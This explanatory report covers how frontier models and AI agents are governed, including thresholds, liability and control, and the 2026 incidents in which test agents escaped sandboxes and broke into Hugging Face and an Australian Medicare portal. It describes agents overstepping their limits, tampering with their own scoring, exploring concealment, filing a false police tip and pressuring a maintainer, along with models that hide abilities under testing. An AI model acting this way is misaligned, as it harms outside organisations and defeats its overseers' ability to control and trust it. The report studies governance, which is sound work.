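# Global governance of frontier and autonomous AI: evaluation thresholds, control and predictability

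## What are frontier models, AI agents and AI decision pipelines?

Frontier models are general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. In late 2026 they include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An AI agent is a system built on such a model that pursues a goal set by a person, choosing its own steps and acting through software tools. An AI decision pipeline is a chain of automated steps that turns data into a decision about people, money or force, with or without a human check. Most regulation assumes that whoever runs an activity can foresee and control its risks, but a growing number of scholars doubt that this holds for these systems. Governments and companies have responded with tests, and with thresholds that trigger duties once a model crosses them.

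### How developers make a general-purpose model

An AI model learns from examples through a method called deep learning, whereas ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, explains deep learning in detail. The model is a network of simple units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, and a large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more.

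In the first stage of training a language model, called pre-training, the network receives a passage of text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. An algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts every weight slightly to make that token more likely. The developer repeats this over trillions of tokens. The resulting model predicts text well but is a poor assistant. In the next stage, post-training, the developer has the model attempt tasks, scores the attempts, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more frequent. Most of the model's polite question-answering, refusals and ability to keep working on a long task come from post-training.

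Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for "floating-point operations") that all this takes. Engineers use a rule of thumb for pre-training: about six operations per weight per token. A model with one trillion weights that reads 15 trillion tokens therefore needs roughly

6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

Training a frontier model can take so much computation that a machine doing a trillion operations a second would need nearly three million years to finish. Developers do it in months by running many thousands of specialised chips in parallel. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which few organisations can pay. The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body, states that private firms produced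 91% of notable models in 2025. It attributes 59 notable models to institutions in the United States, 35 to those in China and 13 to the rest of the world.

Compute appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. But it is a rough guide to ability, and probably becoming less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report* found that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation during use, when a model works through intermediate steps before answering. Two models with the same training compute can differ considerably in ability.

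A frontier model is trained to predict the next word of a text, not to perform a specific task. To predict the next word of a contract, a chemistry textbook or a computer program, it has to learn something about law, chemistry and programming, and the user decides later which of these to draw on. Developers then sell access through channels open to every industry, such as chat services and programming interfaces. As *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) pointed out, one model can end up in thousands of products, some of them in safety-critical sectors. A developer's list of intended uses will therefore be incomplete.

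Anderljung and colleagues also defined "frontier AI" more narrowly than above, as highly capable general models that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale. They admitted that this definition was too imprecise for a statute. Defining the frontier by capability alone avoids that problem and leaves the question of whether a given model is dangerous to testing.

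### One invoice, paid three ways

Suppose a small firm owes a printing company for a batch of catalogues. The order was for €3,900 and the invoice is for €4,200.

People make the choices in advance when they set up ordinary accounting software. For example, the program compares an invoice with the order and, if they differ by more than the 2% that the finance manager allows, moves the invoice to a queue for a clerk to resolve. It applies the same rules to every invoice and stops when no rule covers a case.

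Suppose the clerk now has a chatbot. She pastes in the invoice, the order and the contract and asks why the amounts differ. The chatbot answers that the extra €300 looks like a delivery surcharge under the contract, and recommends payment. It has done part of the interpretation that used to be the clerk's job, and it may be wrong. But no money leaves the account until she sends it, and she can still read the contract herself or phone the printer.

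In the third version, the manager tells an agent to keep the firm's suppliers paid on time and gives it access to the mailbox, the accounts and the bank. The agent finds the invoice, notices the gap, opens the contract and decides that the surcharge explains it. The invoice also has a new bank account number. No one wrote a rule for this case, and a fraudster would be counting on that. The agent may email the printer to ask about the new number, or it may pay without asking.

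| Choice | Ordinary software | Chatbot and clerk | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outcome to aim for | Manager | Manager | Manager |
| Which steps to take | Programmer, in advance | Clerk | Agent |
| Whether the extra €300 is legitimate | Clerk | Clerk, on the chatbot's advice | Agent |
| Whether to query the new bank account | A fixed rule, or the clerk | Clerk | Agent |
| Sending the money | Software, under a fixed rule | Clerk | Agent, perhaps after approval |

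According to the United Nations University, the difference between the last two columns is that an agent can take wrong actions as well as give wrong answers like a chatbot.

The "perhaps" in the last cell covers a wide range of cases. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) sorts agents by the role left to the user. An *operator* directs every action. A *collaborator* plans and works alongside the agent, and a *consultant* supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it gets stuck, reaches a risky step or meets a condition the user set beforehand. An *observer* can only read the logs and press an emergency off switch. OpenAI's "dots", the always-on personal agents it introduced in September 2026, can pay for purchases in the United States, but the user confirms every payment, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100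 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). That makes the user an approver for spending. Feng et al. ask how to stop people at this level from disengaging and approving without looking, as a manager who gets forty requests a week will be tempted to do.

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no widely accepted definition of an agent and compares OpenAI's definition with Anthropic's. OpenAI's covers systems that independently accomplish tasks on a user's behalf, which could arguably include a standing bank order. Anthropic's requires the language model itself to direct its process and its use of tools, so it addresses what matters for control, which is who chooses the steps.

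### Choosing the goal and choosing the means

In all three versions the manager decided that suppliers should be paid, but who chose the method varied. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a study of how four regulatory systems cope with such software, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) call the choice of goal "goal autonomy" and the choice of method "solution autonomy". On their account, only the human user has goal autonomy, while the agent has solution autonomy. The agent works out the means, revises them as new information comes in, can recruit other AI systems, and acts directly on outside systems. They argue that solution autonomy alone is enough to make the agent's actions unexpected, even when the goal is ordinary.

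*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues at IBM Research, 2025) defines agency in purely functional terms. A system has agency if it generates actions towards an objective, represents in some way how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relation changes. An autonomous car qualifies, but a thermostat does not, because it will keep heating a room with the window open and never try anything else. The paper treats agency as a matter of degree, and its conditions do not require a system to set its own goals.

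The broader an agent's instructions, the more its choice of means involves setting goals. "Pay invoice 417" leaves little discretion, but an agent told to "keep our suppliers paid on time" may have to decide whether to draw on the overdraft or which supplier can wait. A manager might well regard those as decisions about the firm's goals.

There is also evidence against the claim that only users have goals. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the UN panel warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. The panel uses "loss of control" to mean that people have no reliable way to steer an autonomous AI system, keep it within limits or shut it down. It did not predict a severe case, but it did not treat that uncertainty as reassurance. Reed and colleagues'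 distinction still describes how people intend agents to work, but users would have to check whether a particular agent does work that way.

### Pipelines, and the companies behind them

An agent chooses its steps as it goes, whereas people usually fix the order of the steps in a decision pipeline beforehand. For example, a bank might use one program to gather a loan applicant's records, a model to estimate the chance of default, a rule to compare the estimate with a cut-off, and another program to send out any refusal. Each step can be simple, but a pipeline can also contain an agent, such as one that reads an applicant's bank statements and decides which further documents to ask for.

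The last step of a decision pipeline matters a great deal for the law. Reed and colleagues distinguish AI that analyses and presents information for a person to decide on from AI that makes the decision and carries it out without human approval. In their view, the first kind does not change who holds regulatory responsibility. They concede that the person may in time start to rubber-stamp whatever the system suggests, in which case the two arrangements hardly differ in practice.

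A series of organisations is behind each of these systems. The UN panel's *Preliminary Report* describes AI systems as machine systems that, broadly, perceive, learn and act. The critic Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected that this definition leaves out the humans who develop and train the models, and that policies based on it will leave them out too. The objection has some force for anyone trying to work out who is responsible for what, so it helps to include these people in the description.

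The *developer* trains the model. The *deployer* adapts it into a service, and there may be several deployers in a row. The *user* uses the service. Reed and colleagues add the *recipient*, who is affected by the results but had no part in producing them. In the invoice case, the developer would be an AI company, the deployer an accounting-software firm that builds a payments agent on the company's model, the user the business that owes the money, and the recipient the printer waiting to be paid.

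The developer, the deployer and the business each know something the others don't. The developer has studied the model's weaknesses but has never heard of the printer. The deployer knows what the payments agent is for, but often has less technical skill than the developer. The business knows its own suppliers and what a wrong payment would cost, but may not know about faults found earlier in the chain. Some risks arise only from the combination of parts, so nobody could find them by inspecting one part. Reed and colleagues conclude that no one in the chain understands or controls all of it.

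The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, calls the developer the "provider". It uses "deployer" for the organisation that uses the system, which is called the user here. Outside the Act, "deployer" usually means the software firm between the developer and the user.

### What agents can do at the end of 2026

The strongest agents now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Researchers track this ability by the length of task an agent can complete alone, measured in human working time. The UN panel's *Preliminary Report* shows that length doubling every 6.6 months over the longer run (about 3.5 times a year) and every 4.6 months since October 2024 (about six times a year). The same report cites an estimate that AI writes 75% of the new code at AI developers. Mediasat reported in December that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users and over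 100 million paying ones. Most of that use is presumably still conversation. OpenAI sells dots only with its paid plans, so the number of paying users is a rough upper limit on how many people could be running one. That month, OpenAI also added dots to its $20-a-month plan worldwide and switched them on by default for large corporate customers.

### Thresholds and governing bodies

Rules for these systems rely on thresholds of different kinds:

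- A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply.
- A *capability threshold* is a described ability which, once a model has it, requires stronger safeguards or a halt.
- A *risk threshold* is a level of expected harm, stated as likelihood and severity, that a developer may not exceed.

Compute and capability thresholds usually apply to the model. The UN panel found in its September brief that the governance problem is moving from models to agents, where much depends on the tools and permissions added later.

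Several bodies appear throughout this report. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. National AI security institutes, of which Britain's is the best known, test frontier models for dangerous abilities on behalf of governments. The UN General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel in 2025. UN News (2026) describes the panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory, meaning that it assesses evidence for governments and cannot bind companies or states.

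## What do existing rules assume about control and prediction?

A financial regulator makes a bank responsible for results, or for taking proper care, and leaves its staff to work out what might go wrong instead of telling them how to handle each transaction. Reed and colleagues argue that this only makes sense if the firm can foresee the risks of its activity, put controls in place against them, and explain afterwards why a control failed. The same party must also have both foresight and control at the same time, because it would be odd to blame a firm for a danger it knew about but couldn't control, or for one it could have stopped but couldn't have known about.

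Regulators could take all this for granted while people made the decisions, and could even leave the standard vague. A judge deciding whether an accountant took "reasonable care" can imagine being in the accountant's position or ask other accountants, but neither method works well for an AI agent.

An agent picks its own means, so the firm that sets its goal cannot list beforehand what it will do, or design controls against actions the firm has not thought of. If harm follows that nobody foresaw or could have prevented, there is no obvious person to hold responsible. The firm's choice to use the agent does not by itself make the firm responsible because, according to Reed and colleagues, the law does not make people answer for every failure of a machine or a human representative. Responsibility depends on which failures they could have foreseen and what precautions they took.

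### What autonomy does to each stage of governance

Reed and colleagues compared British rules for online platforms, data protection law, British financial regulation and the EU AI Act. All rely heavily on governance inside the firm, with the same four stages: identify the risks, install safeguards, monitor for failures, and correct what went wrong. A small firm that lets an agent pay its suppliers would have trouble with every stage.

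A firm can check ordinary accounting software by reading through its rules and asking what happens if each one fails. An AI agent's risks, however, depend on which emails arrive, which tools it can reach and what it has done so far. The developer and the deployer will have built in other risks, which they may not know about or may keep to themselves for commercial reasons. A list of risks can also go out of date while the agent is working. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI models under test got around the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In *When the sandbox won't hold*, Ramesh (2026) reported that the engineer Daniel Alabi thought OpenAI had been wrong to rely on a single assessment of the model's intent at the start of the test. Alabi would repeat the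 assessment whenever the model's abilities change during a task.

Safeguards are hard to choose when the risk is unknown. Reed and colleagues call the choice "largely a matter of informed guesswork", and found that regulators could offer little help. In July 2026 the British data protection regulator's guidance on AI still covered only systems that predate generative AI. Firms hesitate to pay for a safeguard that their regulator may later judge inadequate. But some safeguards need less foresight. If the payments agent has no technical means of paying a new bank account, it can't do so, whatever its reasoning. Reed and colleagues favour hard limits of this kind over policies for reviewing the agent's decisions. However, each limit removes some of the discretion for which the firm wanted an agent.

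Monitoring works only if the people doing it can see and understand what the system is doing and have the authority and time to step in. An agent's behaviour changes from one run to the next and is hard to interpret. Reed and colleagues also warn that rewarding an agent in training for reaching its goal may teach it to get around a monitor that hinders it.

AI agents most weaken the assumption that mistakes can be corrected. When bookkeeping software pays a bill twice, a programmer finds the faulty line and changes it. An agent that has paid a fraudster will give a plausible explanation if asked, but that explanation may not match what caused the payment, and running the task again may not reproduce the mistake. Regulators normally turn one firm's accident into guidance for a whole industry, but they cannot do that if they learn little from the accident about what the next agent will do.

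This is a legal argument, and Reed and colleagues did not measure how often agents fail. It fits an agent with broad instructions much better than one that can only match invoices to orders. An agent is easier to monitor than a clerk, since software can record every message it opens and every payment it makes. Reed and colleagues want supervisors to read these logs while the agent is working, almost certainly with AI systems doing most of the reading. Microsoft helped fund their research, but their main recommendation is to regulate suppliers as well as users, which would probably add to Microsoft's duties.

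### Why a firm might prefer not to know

Suppose a bank monitors its lending system closely and discovers that it refuses one ethnic group too often. The AI Act requires users to suspend a system if they have reason to think it poses a risk. The same finding could also prove unfair processing under data protection law and a breach of the financial regulator's rules. A rival that never checked its own system could say that it didn't know of any problem. Before the discovery, a regulator would have had to show that the bank *should* have known, but now it can use the bank's own records to show that the bank did know.

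Firms probably have the strongest incentive to remain ignorant where a rule penalises them for what they know without requiring them to find out. Reed and colleagues conclude more broadly that firms will naturally prefer ignorance when knowledge comes too late to prevent harm but early enough to establish blame. That seems too strong as a general rule. Data protection law requires organisations to demonstrate that they comply, so a firm that never checked is already in difficulty, and the British regulator's enforcement policy promises credit to those who report themselves. Lawmakers can weaken the incentive to remain ignorant by requiring monitoring and treating disclosure leniently.

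### Demanding a result or demanding a procedure

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, mostly specifies the results organisations must achieve. An organisation that decides why and how to process personal data must process it lawfully and fairly, and must be able to prove that it has done so. Letting an agent choose how to process the data is itself a choice about how to process it, so the organisation stays responsible. Reed and colleagues describe a Dutch case in which the tax authority's scoring system had marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this defence because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output takes on responsibility for it.

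Rules of this kind look absolute, but regulators apply them less strictly. They publish guidance and tend to be lenient with firms that followed it. They also find it hard to justify a heavy penalty for an isolated failure, because no governance system prevents every failure. Reed and colleagues think the standard in practice is close to "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but falls short of a guarantee.

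The AI Act mostly requires procedures. Developers of high-risk systems must put them through a safety process before anyone uses them. Users must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, check the quality of the input data, keep logs, and suspend the system if a risk emerges. An inspector can confirm most of this without judging whether the system is safe. Whether the procedures make anyone safer depends on how well the drafters predicted in 2024 what would go wrong. A duty that suits credit scoring may make no sense for moderating online content. Deepfakes do not fit neatly into the high-risk categories, so the Act's most demanding duties do not apply to the systems that make them.

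Rules about results work better for autonomous systems than rules about procedures do. A ban on discriminatory refusals applies equally to a clerk, a spreadsheet and an AI agent, and legislators can write it without predicting how a refusal will come about. But these rules mostly take effect after the harm, which is a serious weakness when the harm can't be undone, as in a pandemic. To prevent harm on that scale, legislators in practice have to require procedures before release, which makes them depend on someone's forecast again.

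### Earlier versions of the argument

Lawyers raised these problems long before AI agents were on sale. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) gives the example of C-Path, a program that analysed breast cancer samples. It found that the tissue around a tumour predicted a patient's prognosis better than the cancer cells did, contrary to prevailing medical opinion. People search a few familiar options and stop at one that is good enough, whereas a computer can search many more without favouring the familiar ones. Developers want unexpected results like this because they are much of the reason to buy the system. A developer may therefore intend a system to do unforeseen things without intending the particular thing it does, which is awkward for the law. Scherer feared that courts might treat what a system learned after its sale as a new cause of the harm, which would relieve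 the designer of liability and could leave the victim without compensation.

He also distinguished a *local* loss of control, in which the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, from a *general* loss, in which no human can. If a trading program's owner could not stop it but the stock exchange could cut it off, the loss would be local.

Scherer also worried that hobbyists could build AI unseen, with only a personal computer. But he expected large companies to dominate, and at the frontier they do, which makes the main developers easy to find. He was fairly optimistic about the law as a whole, because courts have always adjusted their rules on causation as technology changed, and because regulating how developers build a system is no harder when the finished system is hard to control.

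Anderljung and colleagues moved the argument from the finished system to the general-purpose model behind it. They described three problems:

- *Unexpected capabilities.* A model's overall error falls smoothly as developers add compute and data, but particular skills can appear suddenly, although researchers dispute how real the jumps are. Nobody can test for every possible skill. Users go on finding new ones after release, for instance by telling a model to reason step by step or by connecting it to a search engine.
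- *Unsafe deployment.* Developers cannot reliably make a model refuse harmful requests. Users find wordings that get past its training, and attackers hide instructions in emails that an AI assistant will read. Often the harm depends on context that the developer never sees. The same skill at copywriting serves an office newsletter and a propaganda campaign.
- *Proliferation.* Training a frontier model is expensive, but running a copy is cheap. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week people had posted the weights on several websites.

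The problems compound because a developer that does not know its model has a dangerous skill may publish the weights, which it cannot then take back. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI judged that developers have almost no ability to prevent misuse of models with open weights. It rated that ability for closed models as the maximum possible "but currently insufficient".

Reed and colleagues are mainly concerned with a bank or an online platform that breaks its rules by accident. Anderljung and colleagues worry about people whom no regulator supervises, such as criminals and hostile governments. Rules for banks and hospitals do nothing to stop such people, so Anderljung and colleagues want developers to have duties throughout a model's life, starting before its release.

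### Too early or too late

Policymakers who act before release must rely on incomplete evidence. The UN panel calls this the "evidence dilemma". They need evidence to decide well, but "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late" for the decision. UN News describes a slightly different problem, in which the technology may already have changed by the time there is enough evidence. Faster measurement would address outdated evidence, but evidence that comes too late to act on is a worse problem because a government may know exactly what is wrong and no longer be able to change it.

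If the length of tasks that agents can complete keeps doubling every 4.6 to 6.6 months, it will grow by a factor of between 2^(24/6.6) ≈ 12 and 2^(24/4.6) ≈ 37 during the two years a rule takes to go from draft into force. Governments lose their leverage about as quickly, because they will face much more resistance if they restrict a product after many people and firms depend on it than if they act before its release. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch.

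Developers also hold most of the evidence. Some disclosures are compulsory, but the panel found that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. Few people have tested whether the rules themselves work, though UN News counts more than 40 governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines around the world.

Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said in the United Nations announcement of the report that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That is true, but the lack of a guarantee is not evidence that a catastrophe is likely. The panel described the dilemma as "serious but not insurmountable" and said that most of the instruments governments need already exist.

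### The case for treating AI like everything else

Employers have long been responsible for the actions of employees whose thinking they cannot inspect. A clerk, like an AI agent, can be tricked into sending money to a fraudster's bank account. Firms manage that risk with spending limits, second signatures and insurance, and it has not led anyone to propose a new theory of regulation.

Reed and colleagues at first resist this comparison, because an agent may mistake a correlation for a cause and may accept risks that its user never would, without the user being able to tell. But they return to it when they need a standard. They suggest that an AI system should perform at least as well as a human in the same situation, and that users will have to live with the chance of a rogue agent as they do with the chance of a rogue employee. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 already measures self-driving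 vehicles against careful and competent human drivers. Reed and colleagues conclude that the basic tools of regulation are still appropriate, which puts them closer to their opponents than their opening pages suggest.

Governments have also regulated products before anyone fully understood how they worked or failed, relying on trials and accident investigations where theory was lacking. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but pharmacologists did not work out how it acts until 1971. Authorities certified the Comet, the first jet airliner, before engineers properly understood how metal fatigue could tear open a pressurised cabin. Engineers learned this from two crashes in 1954.

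But in both industries outsiders run the investigations or check the tests, and the UN panel found nothing equally rigorous and standardised for AI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not give outside investigators access to the model chiefly responsible for the attack, and had failed to keep about 10% of the agents' logs. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation like that. The comparison with aircraft therefore supports the claim that governments can regulate AI, but gives little reason to think they regulate it well now.

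In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for continuity. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should stay in control of, and think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. Their use of "normal" includes technologies as important as electricity. Their central claim is that AI spreads slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. They had earlier examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most still ran on simple, decades-old statistical methods.

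Complex models are harder to check. A sepsis detection tool made by the company Epic did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses doctors had already made. Experiences like this make institutions cautious, and regulators require them to be. Governments can also respond to new dangers. After automated trading was suspected of contributing to the Flash Crash, a sudden stock market fall in 2010, new curbs included circuit breakers that halt trading. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) supports part of this account in that it finds regulators had for years applied existing rules to predictive AI in hiring, credit and housing. It adds that enforcing the law against generative AI will require new tools.

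Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, responds to the argument that AI's emergent capabilities make it fundamentally different and justify limits on what companies may release. They prefer resilience, meaning many smaller measures that help society withstand harm. Stephen Downes, who disagrees with the essay, quotes its three objections to "extraordinary" measures: they restrict activity because of anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, they burden people who are not directly responsible, and they bypass normal government. The first objection concerns the other half of the evidence dilemma, the risk of acting too early. Waiting for demonstrated harm is sensible when people can repair the damage and the developer can withdraw the model, but it is poor policy when neither is possible.

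Critics dispute both the reasoning and the forecast. *AI is not normal technology* argues that a gradual arrival does not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that advanced AI will not spread slowly, and that controlling AI systems is not enough unless they also have the right goals.

The evidence on the speed of adoption is mixed. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users look like fast adoption, but Narayanan and Kapoor would ask how much those people rely on it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. The bigger weakness in their case is that slow adoption only protects against mistakes by careful institutions, such as hospitals that wait for approval before using a new tool, and not against criminals, who don't wait for approval.

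### Which differences are of kind, and which of degree?

AI agents differ from earlier automated systems only in degree when it comes to speed. Many years ago, automated trading became too fast for people to react to, and exchanges responded by adding automatic halts. Agents bring the same problem to more areas of life, including some where nobody can reverse the transaction afterwards.

Opacity is also a matter of degree. An agent's explanation of its own conduct is unreliable, but people often misreport their motives too, and people used aspirin for seventy years before anyone could explain how it worked. When regulators can't see how something works, they need it to behave in use as it did in testing, and agents often don't. The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a proposal by Kapoor, Narayanan and others to measure agents' reliability separately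 from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

Copying is harder to classify. A flaw in a widely used model affects thousands of firms at once, whereas an employee's bad judgement affects only one. Agents built on similar models may also all make the same mistake together. Faulty car parts also fail everywhere they are used, and manufacturers deal with this by recalling them. The developer of a closed model can do better than a recall, because it can change or withdraw the model for everyone the same day. With open weights, a recall is impossible. The model is then more like a published recipe than a product, and the law has rarely succeeded in withdrawing information once it is published.

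The UN panel warns that AI models may recognise a test and could then hide a dangerous ability, whether or not a person told them to. This makes them different in kind from drugs and aircraft, which do not behave differently because they are being tested. Employees also behave better under inspection, but employers do not use one inspection to decide whether to deploy thousands of copies of the same worker, as a developer may do after testing an AI model.

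## What did the 2026 incidents with AI agents show?

Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing reached the internet without permission. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, and in a separate case entered an Australian government website. The models mainly responsible were internal prototypes that OpenAI did not intend to release. Anthropic, Meta and Google have since confirmed similar cases.

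### What OpenAI asked for and what the agents did

The Hugging Face attack began during a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. To measure the most a model can do, OpenAI switches off the filters that normally stop its products from helping with high-risk hacking. It expected each agent to work on its problems alone, in a sealed computer environment.

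OpenAI's technical report of 26 August traces the trouble back to a routine training task. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. It had no internet access, which made the task impossible, though OpenAI had not intended that. The agent kept looking for a way to reach the internet and failed. Four days later, another agent, which lacked a protein database file, left a note on a shared server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board that OpenAI had not planned.

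In July, agents taking the hacking test got past the restrictions on their environment and went to Hugging Face, where they expected to find material that would help them pass. The research institute METR investigated with Redwood Research. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR counted about 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, and about 1,200 that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* adds that some agents tried to interfere with their own scoring and others explored ways to hide what they had done.

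The damage was limited. Agents downloaded four private code repositories, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* reports that the agents reached no customer content except five datasets, apparently connected with the tests. The agents also did not copy themselves elsewhere. FAI's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the models' weights stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout, so OpenAI could still switch them off. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model.

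### Who noticed

OpenAI had several chances to catch this earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found other instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the hacking test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the shared server, and investigators found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. The managers responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the message board.

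Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, asking whether OpenAI's data was safe. Two days later, another internal alert led OpenAI staff to files saved by the agents that contained Hugging Face login credentials, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI discovered it was behind the attack when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. Hugging Face's evidence also included the address of an OpenAI server.

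OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July. The FBI was involved by 25 July, according to the OECD's machine-written summary, *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026).

### A question about skin medicines

The Australian case began with a request for published statistics. In June, OpenAI was giving an experimental model research questions like those users might ask, including how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. ACS's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government later tabled in parliament, to reconstruct what followed. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal that an agency called Services Australia runs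 for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

OpenAI found this only when it reviewed old training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the review also identified activity at three other Australian bodies, but found no access to individual medical or crime records at any of them. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the Medicare information "not particularly sensitive", but was concerned that the agent had got past the barrier without being asked to.

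OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. It told Services Australia on 10 September by emailing an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff opened the email about 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, informed Australia's signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline, but rated the impact as low. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September.

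Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it gave notice was unacceptable, according to AP's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*. He announced an inquiry into whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's security agencies had missed the intrusion. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). On 6 October, it conceded that it had botched its handling of the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

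### Incidents at other developers

*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) noted in August that Anthropic's agents had also entered companies' systems from supposedly secure test environments. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions.

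On 9 October Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. iTnews' *Anthropic discloses fake tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* highlighted a July incident in which a small Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam.

Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test, according to CNN. In September, The Indian Express reported a similar admission by Google (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

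In July, a government tester, the UK AI Security Institute, also had an incident while testing Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and hacking safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted, and it published its findings in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*.

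### How long notification took

| Incident | Event | Developer noticed | Affected body heard from developer | Delay from event to notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July (alert), 20 July (link to Hugging Face) | 20 July | 9 days |
| Services Australia | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 83 days |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | July | Date not published | Date not published | About two months |

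The Philadelphia police called their delay "unacceptable", the same word that Albanese used. In Australia, news of the breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. For about 54 days OpenAI had not recorded the breach, for the next 29 it had but did not tell Services Australia, and the last nine passed within the government. A legal duty to report would shorten the 29-day period. Kaye (2026), in *Anthropic tells Australia it’s open to laws requiring reporting*, reports that Anthropic would accept such a duty, and Australia is preparing AI laws for 2027. But a developer cannot report a breach it has not noticed, so only better monitoring would shorten the first 54 days.

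Public authorities did not find the intrusion first in any of these cases. Hugging Face, a technology firm with its own security staff, detected the intrusion into its systems, but Services Australia did not and had to rely on OpenAI's account, which changed. The email of 10 September said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, and a briefing for the responsible minister eight days later repeated this. But OpenAI's public statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

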